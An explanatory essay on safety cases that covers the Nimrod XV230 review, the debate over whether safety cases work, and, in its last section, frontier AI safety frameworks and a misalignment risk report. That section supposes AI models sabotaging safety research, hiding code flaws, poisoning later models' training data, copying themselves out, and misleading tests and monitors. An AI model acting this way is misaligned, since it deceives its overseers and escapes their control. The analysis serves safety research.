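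The ministry's project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the work, without enough supervision, and did not read the reports carefully. After accepting the reports, the team assessed the outstanding risks itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, later told the inquest that the hazard assessment contained mistakes. He also said that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

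Several organisations relied on each other's checks in the Nimrod safety case, as they did on the Cambrian railway line. The Cambrian fault lay deep in the software, but even someone without engineering knowledge could have opened the Nimrod reports, counted the open hazards and seen that the case was unfinished.

### What the case contained about fire

For some hazards the case was worse than incomplete, because it listed protection that did not exist. The Military Aviation Authority now uses these errors to teach people what to avoid:

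| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fire protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines started | It supplied the air-conditioning pack throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot-air pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some parts had none |
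| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The figure of one leak in a million hours doesn't fit the RAF's records. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year (an invented number), it would have had one leak a century. Perhaps the engineers meant a million hours for each coupling. If every aircraft had 300 couplings (also an invented number), the fleet would have had about three leaks a year, a tenth of what the RAF recorded in 1988.

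Aircrew could have corrected the second entry, and maintenance staff could have corrected the fourth, but nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, helped write the case. Few people there knew it existed. The only computer with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

The safety case also did not reflect new information. In November 2004, while work on it was still under way, the hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake-up call", but nobody considered what it meant for the safety case, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

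The review concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The claim that it would have identified the risk is convincing, since the RAF already knew that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling and get back into the fuselage further aft. Whether it would have prevented the loss also depends on what the ministry would have done with the finding. The ministry might have stopped using the duct in flight or accepted the risk until the Nimrod retired.

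### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main explanation for the poor work is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were documenting something they already knew, so hazards left open would not have seemed urgent.

Thirty years of flying without such a fire is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If fires of this kind happened at random, once every 30 years on average, the fleet would have a 37 per cent chance of going 30 years without one. If they happened once every ten years, the chance would be 5 per cent. This calculation assumes that the aircraft and its use stayed the same, but both changed. The duct had been used regularly in flight only since about 1979, and the permanent refuelling equipment had existed only since about 1989. Operations over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq then made the flying more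 intensive, while the aircraft aged and the ministry kept postponing their retirement.

The RAF had lost other Nimrods to different causes, including XW666, whose crew ditched it after a punctured fuel tank led to a fire they could not put out.

The assumption that the aircraft was safe also suited an organisation that was short of money, because a safety case that started from it was unlikely to uncover problems that were expensive to fix. The ministry's logistics branch was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years, through more than 900 initiatives. A former senior RAF officer told the review that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead, whereas earlier the priority had been airworthiness.

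### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave used the term "paper safety" for safety documentation that satisfies a requirement without reducing risk. He thought the problem went well beyond the Nimrod and listed 12 faults in military safety cases.

Several of the faults were in the documents themselves, which were too long, repetitive and hard to understand, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Haddon-Cave suspected that some of the length was meant to justify the invoice and give the report a "thud factor". The cost was often out of proportion to the risk.

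He also objected to who wrote the safety cases. Project teams routinely hired consultants who knew little about operating or maintaining the equipment and might never have seen it, while the people who did know it had little say. In some consultancies, secretaries had prepared the cases. For older aircraft, the writers often did what he called archaeology, collecting design documents from decades earlier and describing the aircraft as designed, without considering its age and wear.

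The remaining faults concern the purpose of safety cases. Authors wrote them to comply with a rule, and tried to show that the equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked that the process had taken place but not whether the case was good, and the case then went unused.

Haddon-Cave judged that "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases had these faults, but gave no count. Railway witnesses had independently described much the same faults to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash. Mr Brown, an assistant chief inspector of railways, called the use of outside consultants to produce safety cases "completely ineffective". Major Holden, a former inspector, complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

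Graphical notation doesn't prevent paper safety. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN diagrams several yards long, and thought readers took false comfort from their complexity. He recommended a 2008 article by Kelly on the traps that authors fall into. In one of them, a diagram links the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" directly to the hazard log as evidence. Someone could have drawn the same diagram for the Nimrod, and it would have looked complete even though 40 per cent of the hazards in the log were open.

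Kelly's article also uses the term "apologetic safety case" for one that makes excuses when a finished design has a problem and a redesign would cost too much. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case made no such excuses, because they had not recognised the problem with the aircraft.

### What Haddon-Cave proposed, and what changed

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite" (the initials spell SHAPED). He proposed calling them "Risk Cases", to remind people that they were about managing risk, not assuming safety. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid, who advised him on older equipment, thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the case that the designers should have written decades earlier. They advised that engineers should instead identify the hazards, ask which existing controls are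 inadequate, and fix the worst first.

This advice fits the Nimrod well. A team that started with the hottest pipes and the most frequent fuel leaks would have needed a few conversations at RAF Kinloss and a look inside the aircraft, but very little searching through old records.

The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, Haddon-Cave told an oil industry conference in 2013, in a speech published as the Judiciary of England and Wales' *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, and the authority issued its new rules in August 2011. The rules made named commanders, called duty holders, personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. Some of his proposals for safety cases did not survive in their original form:

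| Recommended in 2009 | In the current manual |
|---|---|
| Rename safety cases "Risk Cases" | The name is "Air System Safety Case" |
| Define one as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" | The definition is still a structured argument supported by evidence |
| Have the regulator own each case | The buyer and then the operator own it, and the regulator stands apart |
| Write cases in-house, not in industry | The ministry or the armed services own the case, except where a contractor operates the aircraft |
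| Give operators and maintainers a major role | Future operators have to endorse the description of how the aircraft will be used |

The authority was probably right to depart from the second and third recommendations. A confident letter from a senior engineer might count as "reasonable confirmation", whereas the older definition at least requires reasons and evidence. If the regulator owned the case, it would have to judge its own work.

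The new approach to ownership deals with one of the Nimrod's worst problems. A commander who is personally responsible for the aircraft has good reason to ask how many hazards are open. But the commander may not have the time or knowledge to judge the answers, and engineers elsewhere still produce much of the evidence.

Spending more also did not guarantee a better case. According to Human Factors 101, consultants' fees for a second Nimrod safety case came to more than £3 million, at least seven times the price of the first.

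By 2013 Haddon-Cave thought the authority was well on the way to becoming a world-class organisation. In his 2017 speech he called safety cases "invaluable" and said the Nimrod does not discredit them in general. But he warned that they can become a "comfort blanket" for people who don't want to face the risks, and he repeated his 12 criticisms and his recommendations. He offered no evidence on whether military safety cases had improved since 2009, so the speech is better read as a defence of the method than as an assessment of the reforms.

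### Whether the problem came back

The best evidence that paper safety continued after the reforms comes from the regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. It said safety cases were "all too often" just a store of evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to the claim. Its auditors found that people had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a good case, especially when buying an aircraft and bringing it into service. The ministry then had to restrict how the armed forces could use some equipment because nobody had dealt with the hazards in time.

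The authority was created in 2010, so its audits must have taken place after the Nimrod Review. The audits led the authority to commission research from Niteworks, a partnership between the ministry, industry and universities, which reported in October 2016. Niteworks found that many safety cases treated equipment risks separately from everything else. For example, a team might assess the fuel system thoroughly but never connect it with how crews refuel in flight. The stages and owners in the current manual are largely a response to this research.

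The authority gives no figures, so "all too often" could mean a quarter of the cases or most of them. It also had a reason to stress the faults, since it was explaining why it wanted new rules. But it was admitting that its own 2011 rules had not solved the problem, which regulators are reluctant to do.

Later equipment problems are harder to interpret. In November 2016 the press reported that the RAF had grounded its six Sentry radar aircraft because of electrical faults. At a seminar the following year, engineers discussed the Sentry's insulation blankets, whose covering was of a type that helped spread the fire on a Swissair airliner in 1998. Aerossurance questioned how much had changed since 2006 because of this, but credited the people then in charge of the Sentry's airworthiness with positive action. The RAF found the electrical faults in a routine inspection and stopped flying the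 aircraft, a much better outcome than the Nimrod's, whether or not the safety case contributed.

The Army has had similar difficulties with Ajax, a new armoured vehicle. It halted trials in 2021 after soldiers reported harm from noise and vibration, and paused use of the vehicle in November 2025 when soldiers fell ill on an exercise. The ministry requires safety assurance before such trials, so the assurance must have failed. The injuries alone can't show whether the safety case left out the vibration, wrongly rated it as tolerable, or contained a warning that nobody acted on.

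## Does writing a safety case make a system safer?

Writing a safety case has led some companies to find and fix serious hazards. But nobody has shown that it prevents more accidents than spending the same money on other safety activities. Some critics think it can do harm, because engineers who have to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't.

### Seven claimed benefits

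Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, tried to establish what supporters believe assurance cases achieve. They relied on published literature and on interviews in which people described their own work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, list the seven claims that came out of this. The table compares each claim with the evidence for it:

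| Claimed benefit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Assurance cases succeed where they are suitable | Accounts of large projects, which amount to detailed anecdotes |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Offshore companies found hazards while writing them, but without a comparison with other methods |
| They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice | Possibly better cooperation between railway companies; on the Nimrod, organisations wrongly relied on each other's checks |
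| They organise information better than conventional methods | Assessors' opinions, and reading experiments on other kinds of document |
| They deal with modern certification problems | Arguments that rules can't keep up with new technology |
| They offer an efficient route to certification | No reliable cost comparison; some offshore companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost |
| They are a practical and robust way to show due diligence | The opinion of a truck maker's lawyer, who also feared that opponents would exploit the gaps |

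Only the claims about success and comprehensiveness are directly about safety. A company could file its documents neatly, get its certificate quickly and win in court, and still sell a dangerous product. But the claim about success is almost impossible to refute, because a supporter can explain any failure by saying that an assurance case wasn't suitable there.

### What safety cases have changed

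The best evidence that writing a safety case makes a system safer is specific changes to oil and gas platforms. Peter Wilkinson worked for Britain's offshore safety regulator in the 1990s and helped develop its safety case regime. In *Safety Cases: Success or Failure?* (2002), he describes an operator that saw safety case regulations coming, rethought where to put its living quarters, and built a separate support structure for the quarters, connected to the rest of the platform by a 70-metre bridge. The operator chose the bridge's length by predicting what would happen if a riser, a pipe that carries oil or gas up to the platform, failed.

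While preparing its case, another operator found long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications. Onshore, some companies discovered before the regulator had examined their reports that they could keep smaller stocks of dangerous substances. This supports Wilkinson's view that the main benefit comes from preparing the case, not from the finished document.

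A less encouraging example is a gas platform whose main export pipeline ran beside the accommodation block. The operator's risk calculation indicated that no changes were necessary, but good engineering practice suggested otherwise, so the operator strengthened the blast walls and pipe supports and fitted an automatic system to release the pressure. If everyone had trusted the calculation, the safety case would have helped to justify leaving the platform as it was.

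These examples show that safety cases can lead to improvements, but an ordinary hazard analysis might have found the missing valves too. The offshore industry had also just lost 167 people on Piper Alpha, so some operators would probably have made changes whatever the regulations required.

In 1995, researchers at Aberdeen University assessed the costs and benefits of the offshore regulations and concluded that companies had become more aware of risk, managed safety better and directed their safety spending more effectively. Wilkinson adds that managers and most workers at hazardous installations thought safety cases very successful, but he accepts that their opinions aren't enough evidence. People who have spent months on a case have a motive to believe it was worthwhile.

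### Why the evidence is poor

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed safety cases in six British industries. Experts on each industry summarised the literature, and two other experts checked each summary. The review found that industries had adopted safety cases without empirical evidence that they worked, because writing down the reasoning seemed obviously better than leaving it unwritten. Two of the researchers, Kelly and Habli, have spent years developing safety case methods, which makes this admission somewhat more credible.

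British regulations require safety reports for sites with dangerous chemicals. An official review found no direct evidence that these regulations had reduced the risk of accidents. On the railways, serious train accidents continued to decline after safety cases were introduced in 1994, and Sujan and colleagues think the cases probably helped to maintain this trend during privatisation. But the decline had started earlier, and several other things changed at the same time, so the effect of the cases can't be isolated from these figures.

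Habli and colleagues say better studies are scarce because real cases are kept secret, the research takes a lot of time, and few people fund it. There are also no control groups. A carmaker won't pay two teams to develop the same emergency braking function, one with a safety case and one without, so researchers can compare them.

Even with control groups, counting major accidents would take too long. Suppose 200 installations each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident every year. They should have about four accidents in 20 years. If safety cases then halve the risk, there should be about two in the next 20 years. But there is a 24 per cent chance of two or fewer even if the safety cases do nothing. Researchers would have to follow 200 installations with safety cases and 200 without for about 230 years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of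 statistical significance.

### Showing how an effect comes about

Habli and colleagues think researchers should therefore study how safety cases work as well as whether they work. They distinguish variance theories, in which one thing changes with another (for example, engineers who write safety cases know more about the risks), from process theories, which describe the steps that connect the two.

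In the braking example, a process theory might begin with an engineer who writes the claim that the car stops for pedestrians at dusk and notices that all the track tests took place in daylight. She asks for tests at dusk, the car fails them, and the developers improve the camera. Fewer cars then hit pedestrians. Researchers could observe every step except the last within a single project. If the manager refused to pay for the dusk tests, the researchers would also learn where the process had stopped.

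A plausible chain of steps doesn't prove that accidents fall, since the new camera might make the car brake for more shadows. It is also easy to invent a plausible chain that ends in harm. Habli and colleagues want researchers to compare rival theories, including some unfavourable to safety cases, and see which fits best. They don't take "no effect" seriously as a possibility, because a safety case at least uses money that could have paid for something else.

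They outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a safety case in GSN with a detailed hazard log and with the records that the aviation software standard DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well engineers understood the hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years of operation. One hypothesis is that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make little difference for the wheel brakes of a conventional airliner but would reduce safety events on an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. They haven't run the study and expect a thorough version to be expensive.

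In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) complain that twenty years of academic discussion produced "a near-total absence of evaluation". They recommend that researchers watch people at work instead of concentrating on accidents, which are rare and open to too many interpretations. For safety cases, researchers could sit in on the meeting where a team discusses a failed test and note whether anybody mentions the case.

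### Do diagrams help readers?

The claim that assurance cases organise information well should be easier to test, because a reading experiment takes hours instead of decades. The closest experiments concern security risks. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* compared how well people answered questions about the same risks shown in a table or a diagram. Readers of the table did better on simple questions and on some complex ones.

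*Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* reports that the participants in these early experiments were master's students and that the diagrams relied on icons. Readers of GSN diagrams might do better, because the boxes contain whole sentences. In a separate experiment with models of security threats, people understood text and graphical annotations equally well but took 23 per cent less time per task with the graphical ones.

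In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) tested experimentally whether the notation used for a safety case influences the structure of the argument people write. This is relevant to how authors think, but a different structure isn't necessarily a better one. Heavner and Holloway (2017) proposed two formats without diagrams for readers who find graphical notation difficult.

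None of this shows whether diagrams help reviewers find bad arguments. To test that, researchers could plant ten flaws in the braking case, give half the reviewers a diagram and the other half the same argument in prose, and count the flaws each group finds in two hours.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. At the time, many people were suggesting that the United States adopt safety cases. She argued against the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her reasons in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list.

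Leveson's main objection to safety cases is confirmation bias, which she thinks affects reviewers as well as the engineers who write the case. She thinks most of the published safety cases she has seen are incorrect. She prefers detailed rules based on past experience. She later added that following a required process isn't subject to this bias, because the company doesn't choose what evidence to give the regulator.

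Leveson also doubted that regulators could review safety cases adequately. If each company can make any kind of argument, the regulator needs experts on every kind, and they might not want to work for a government salary. Norway's offshore regulator had about 100 well-qualified people checking 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson expected that under these conditions a safety case regime would leave the industry without adequate oversight. Some companies that contacted her seemed to favour safety cases because they hoped to escape the existing rules.

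Finally, she wants advocates to provide evidence. Civil aviation has one of the best safety records of any industry, and it certifies aircraft without safety cases.

### Wilkinson's reply

Wilkinson's review of Leveson's 2011 paper concentrates on how she used the evidence. She had written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates", but gave no source. Wilkinson says that data from the North Sea don't support her claim. He also thinks she relied too much on the Nimrod safety case, which was notoriously bad, and quoted too little from a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra. Vectra had found good support for the claim that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards, but mixed views on their effect on safety culture. Some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

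He agrees that confirmation bias matters and says this is why Britain and Australia have regulators who rigorously challenge each offshore safety case. He also points out that detailed rules contain their own safety claim, that anyone who follows them will be safe.

Wilkinson is right about the Nimrod, because one accident can show how a safety case fails but not how often safety cases fail. To estimate that, someone would need to know how many equally poor cases belonged to aircraft that never crashed, and how many good ones prevented an accident. But the North Sea figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they can't show whether accidents became rarer when it was introduced. He also doesn't provide the evidence Leveson demands that safety cases work better than the alternatives.

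Leveson is persuasive about the bias, as Hawkins accepts, but her claim that a required process avoids it is too strong. Someone following a process still has to decide which hazards are credible and whether a strange test result comes from a fault in the car or in the instruments. Another contributor to the *NYTimes* discussion called the bias "a natural human failing" that affects every kind of regulation. Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf don't suffer badly from it. A participant in a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors approached it.

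Wilkinson and Leveson disagree less about regulators than they seem to. Wilkinson relies on a competent and well-funded regulator to counter confirmation bias, and Leveson complains that the United States didn't have one. If both are right, a country that adopts safety cases without paying for expert reviewers will introduce confirmation bias and have no adequate way to counter it.

Wilkinson and Leveson also both had a personal stake in the question. Wilkinson helped to build the British regime and then the Australian one. Leveson developed STAMP, a well-known rival approach to accidents. Rae and colleagues criticise both STAMP and safety cases for a lack of testing.

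### Detailed standards as an alternative

Alan Wassyng and three colleagues asked in 2010 whether there was a case against safety cases for software. According to Habli and colleagues, Wassyng's group proposed that developers follow highly prescriptive standards written for their field, with strong inspection like that in civil engineering. For emergency braking, such a standard might specify the size of the test dummies, the speeds, the lighting and how many tests the car has to pass.

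This would make review much easier. An inspector who has seen 50 braking systems tested in the same way can recognise an unusual result, and a manufacturer can't use a clever argument to justify leaving out the dusk tests. Wilkinson himself gives an example of detailed rules that seem to have worked. In 1965 Britain required an appointed person to inspect and test every safety device on a power press after anyone had set its tools. Many people credited the rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, although Wilkinson doubts that anyone researched the reasons in detail and thinks active inspectors were essential.

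The evidence for prescriptive standards is also thin. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, observe that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, despite aviation's good safety record. Airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft, and investigators study their accidents closely, so this experience may have contributed as much to the record as the form of the rules.

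Detailed rules work well in stable fields such as power presses. Offshore platforms are often unique, and Wilkinson argues that they therefore need a different approach from the US Navy's submarines. Leveson had praised the submarines' safety record, which the Navy achieved without safety cases.

A regulator can use both safety cases and prescriptive rules, as Lord Cullen recommended after Piper Alpha. In the British regime, once the regulator accepts a company's safety case, operating in any other way is an offence, so the company's argument becomes a set of rules. A safety case can also show why the rules are sufficient. Tracy White, replying to Leveson, described meeting people from prescriptive industries who argued only that their system was safe because they had done x, y and z, without explaining why those steps were enough for their particular project.

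### How a case becomes paperwork

Haddon-Cave's term "paper safety" describes the result on the Nimrod, but competent, honest people can also produce paper safety. Researchers have suggested several ways this happens.

Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander have written about safety activities that cannot reveal a problem. If an auditor checks that every hazard in the log has a signature, the system will pass whether or not the controls work. Suppose 10 per cent of systems have a serious flaw, and the audit passes every sound system and 95 per cent of the flawed ones. Of the systems that pass, 9.5 per cent are flawed. The audit has provided almost no information, but the managers may feel much more confident and cancel a test that would have found the flaw.

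*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. It defines safety work as activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury. Because the safety of work is very hard to measure, organisations show evidence of safety work instead. For example, a carmaker that can't demonstrate the accidents it has prevented can still show a regulator 60 completed documents.

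Rae and Provan think this serves a purpose even when it prevents no injuries, because an organisation that can't convince customers and regulators that it is doing enough for safety may have to stop operating. A safety case that nobody uses to make decisions can therefore still be worth its cost to the company, which helps explain why companies keep writing them.

*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety to others and social tasks. Their organisations made it hard for them to improve physical conditions, and they often couldn't state the objective of what they were doing. Someone who writes a safety case in an office far from the test track is in much the same position, although the study wasn't about safety cases.

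Paperwork can also take time away from other safety work. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. Its example is again the Nimrod, so it doesn't show how common this culture is.

These explanations make different predictions, which researchers could check along with the more hopeful theory that writing a case makes engineers think:

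| Explanation | When it should appear | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the case makes engineers think | The authors know the system and can still change it | Teams find no more hazards than similar teams that spend the same hours on analysis |
| Confirmation bias | The authors have to reach a fixed conclusion, and reviewers share their assumptions | People arguing for safety find as many planted flaws as people arguing against it |
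| The activity can't reveal a problem | Checks cover signatures and documents, and no result would delay approval | The same checks regularly find real faults, including planted ones |
| Safety work replaces evidence of safety | Outsiders demand proof, safety is hard to measure, and operators don't use the case | Operators consult the case and change what they do because of it |
| Paperwork uses up time | Budgets are fixed and the same people write, test and inspect | Hours of testing and inspection stay the same as the case grows |

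More than one of these can be true of the same safety case. An operator might find a missing valve while writing the case, then show the finished document to the regulator and otherwise leave it unused. Wilkinson's account of improved platforms is therefore compatible with Haddon-Cave's account of paper safety.

A company could test its review process fairly cheaply by planting an error in a draft safety case, such as citing a track test that used an old version of the braking software. If the reviewers approve the draft, managers have reason to doubt the reviewers' other approvals. One person outside the review would need to record the error and correct it before anyone used the case to decide whether to sell the car.

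## What do AI companies write to show that a model is safe?

Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, publish three main kinds of safety document. A safety framework states which dangers a company tests for and what it must show before it trains or releases a model. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its test results. A risk report gives the company's argument about how much danger its models pose as of a given date. Companies seldom call any of these a safety case, but a risk report can closely resemble one.

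A system card is mostly evidence. It may cover dozens of tests of, for example, whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or whether it deceives its users. It usually includes the company's verdict on each danger, but readers may have to guess how the tests support that verdict, as Kelly did with hundreds of pages of fault trees.

### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Comparisons of these documents go out of date quickly, since Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026.

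| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | How much catastrophic risk remains, and why the benefits justify it | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | The risk from each dangerous capability is acceptable |
| Argument | Written out in a risk report | Divided between a report on capabilities and one on safeguards | A safety case |
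| Evidence | Tests of capabilities and behaviour; safeguards in place | Tests of capabilities and of safeguards | Tests of capabilities; attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| Reviewer | Staff, and sometimes outsiders | An internal safety advisory group | A company governance body |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee | A company governance body |
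| When to revise | Every three to six months, and for certain more capable or riskier models | For new frontier models and significant changes in deployment | When new tests or threats call for it |

Only Google DeepMind's version requires a document called a safety case before general release. It doesn't commit the company to publishing the case, so outsiders can know that one should exist but may not be able to examine its reasoning.

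Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning but now promises less about the result. The first version of its policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, but says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. It argues that a careful developer who pauses while others continue could leave the world less safe.

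A British safety case has to show that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), whereas Anthropic has to state the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic partly justifies going ahead by saying that its competitors are doing the same, it must compare its safeguards with theirs. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must also approve the report.

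### How safety cases reached AI

Researchers proposed safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, published that March, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer could argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. In October, Marie Buhl and colleagues explained in *Safety cases for frontier AI* how a company could write such a case and how company policies or regulators could use it. They acknowledged that much remained to be done before safety cases could inform major decisions. Britain's AI Security Institute also began working on safety cases that year, and its researchers later published sketches and templates.

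Anthropic's policy soon included a related duty to write an "affirmative case" once a model could automate enough AI research. The case would have to identify the main risks from misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and explain how the company had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate that much research. But the company was finding it increasingly hard to be sure of this, and the assessment was more subjective than it wanted, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

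Anthropic issued its first full risk report in February 2026, after a pilot the previous autumn. The pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model acting by itself in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot, presents it as Anthropic's first attempt at a safety case for misalignment.

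### A risk report as claim, argument and evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons in 186 pages. The part on misalignment has eight numbered claims, so it is easy to compare with a safety case. It mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, both as they stood on 15 July.

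Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, it might do poor safety research on purpose, hide a flaw in code, corrupt the training data of a later model, or copy itself to outside computers. The argument then distinguishes misalignment that the company knows about from misalignment it may have missed, and divides the second kind by whether it would appear everywhere or only in certain situations. In outline, the risk from each is

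probability that it exists × harm it could do unchecked × probability that safeguards fail

The top claim is that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. The table shows how the eight claims support it, and where a step is missing or in doubt:

| Claim | Main evidence or reasoning | Missing or doubtful step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to defeat oversight unnoticed) | Assessments of what they can do unnoticed | Why a test would reveal an ability to defeat tests |
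| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The incidents so far, none of them catastrophic | Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one incident |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment that appears everywhere is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments, the training process and alignment tests | Why these four kinds of evidence wouldn't all fail together |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low | Similar but weaker evidence, plus the difficulty of causing a catastrophe | Whether the tests include the situations that matter |
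| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Monitoring, code review and restricted access | Whether a model that misled the tests could also mislead the monitors |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Similar safeguards | The same doubt, with more at stake |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Anthropic's own analysis of the eight pathways | An independent search for others |
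| 8. The risk from misalignment that someone creates deliberately is low | It would be difficult, and few people would have a motive | Evidence about insiders' motives |

Anthropic deserves credit for making the completeness of its hazard list an explicit claim (claim 7), which a reviewer can challenge. In the emergency braking example, completeness was only an assumption. The company also records several of the other doubts as limitations, or "defeaters" in the vocabulary of safety cases. It concedes that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, may recognise tests more often than it believes, and may change suddenly as they grow.

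Much of the rest depends on claim 1, because Anthropic treats finding no sign of severe misalignment as evidence that there is none, which is reasonable only if a misaligned model couldn't hide. Anthropic rates two of the four arguments for claim 3 as making such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two as making it "somewhat unlikely", but concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". If each argument had a 30 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a misaligned model and they failed independently, all four would fail less than 1 per cent of the time. But if they all fail whenever a model can hide its aims, the chance stays near 30 per cent. Similarly, on the Cambrian railway line, one stopped thread disabled both the speed restrictions and the screen meant to check them.

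The argument also lacks a threshold for deciding whether a "low" risk is acceptable. The report discusses the benefits of Anthropic's work separately, but a reader who agreed with all eight claims could still think the remaining risk is too high.

Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Because the company changed its conclusion when the evidence changed, it had not written the report simply to confirm its earlier verdict.

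### Filters that were switched off

The August report also disclosed that Anthropic's automatic filters, which are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, had not covered everyone they should have. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters didn't run on conversations with the outside contractors who give feedback on the models, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the filters and the records that would have revealed the gap.

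Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. The remaining 62 don't suggest a disaster, but the search relied on a model to recognise what the filters should have caught.

The Nimrod safety case had a similar fault, since it listed a fire suppression system that the compartment didn't have. Anthropic issued its February report while the filters were off for these contractors, and in August it downgraded that report's verdict. An explicit claim that the filters cover every route to the model might have prompted someone to list and check each route, or just to write "filters deployed" and move on. In an April risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already admitted that certain errors reflected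 a standard of rigour that wouldn't be good enough for more capable models.

### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Clymer's and Buhl's groups both justified using safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification no longer applies if AI developers don't carry over those industries' techniques.

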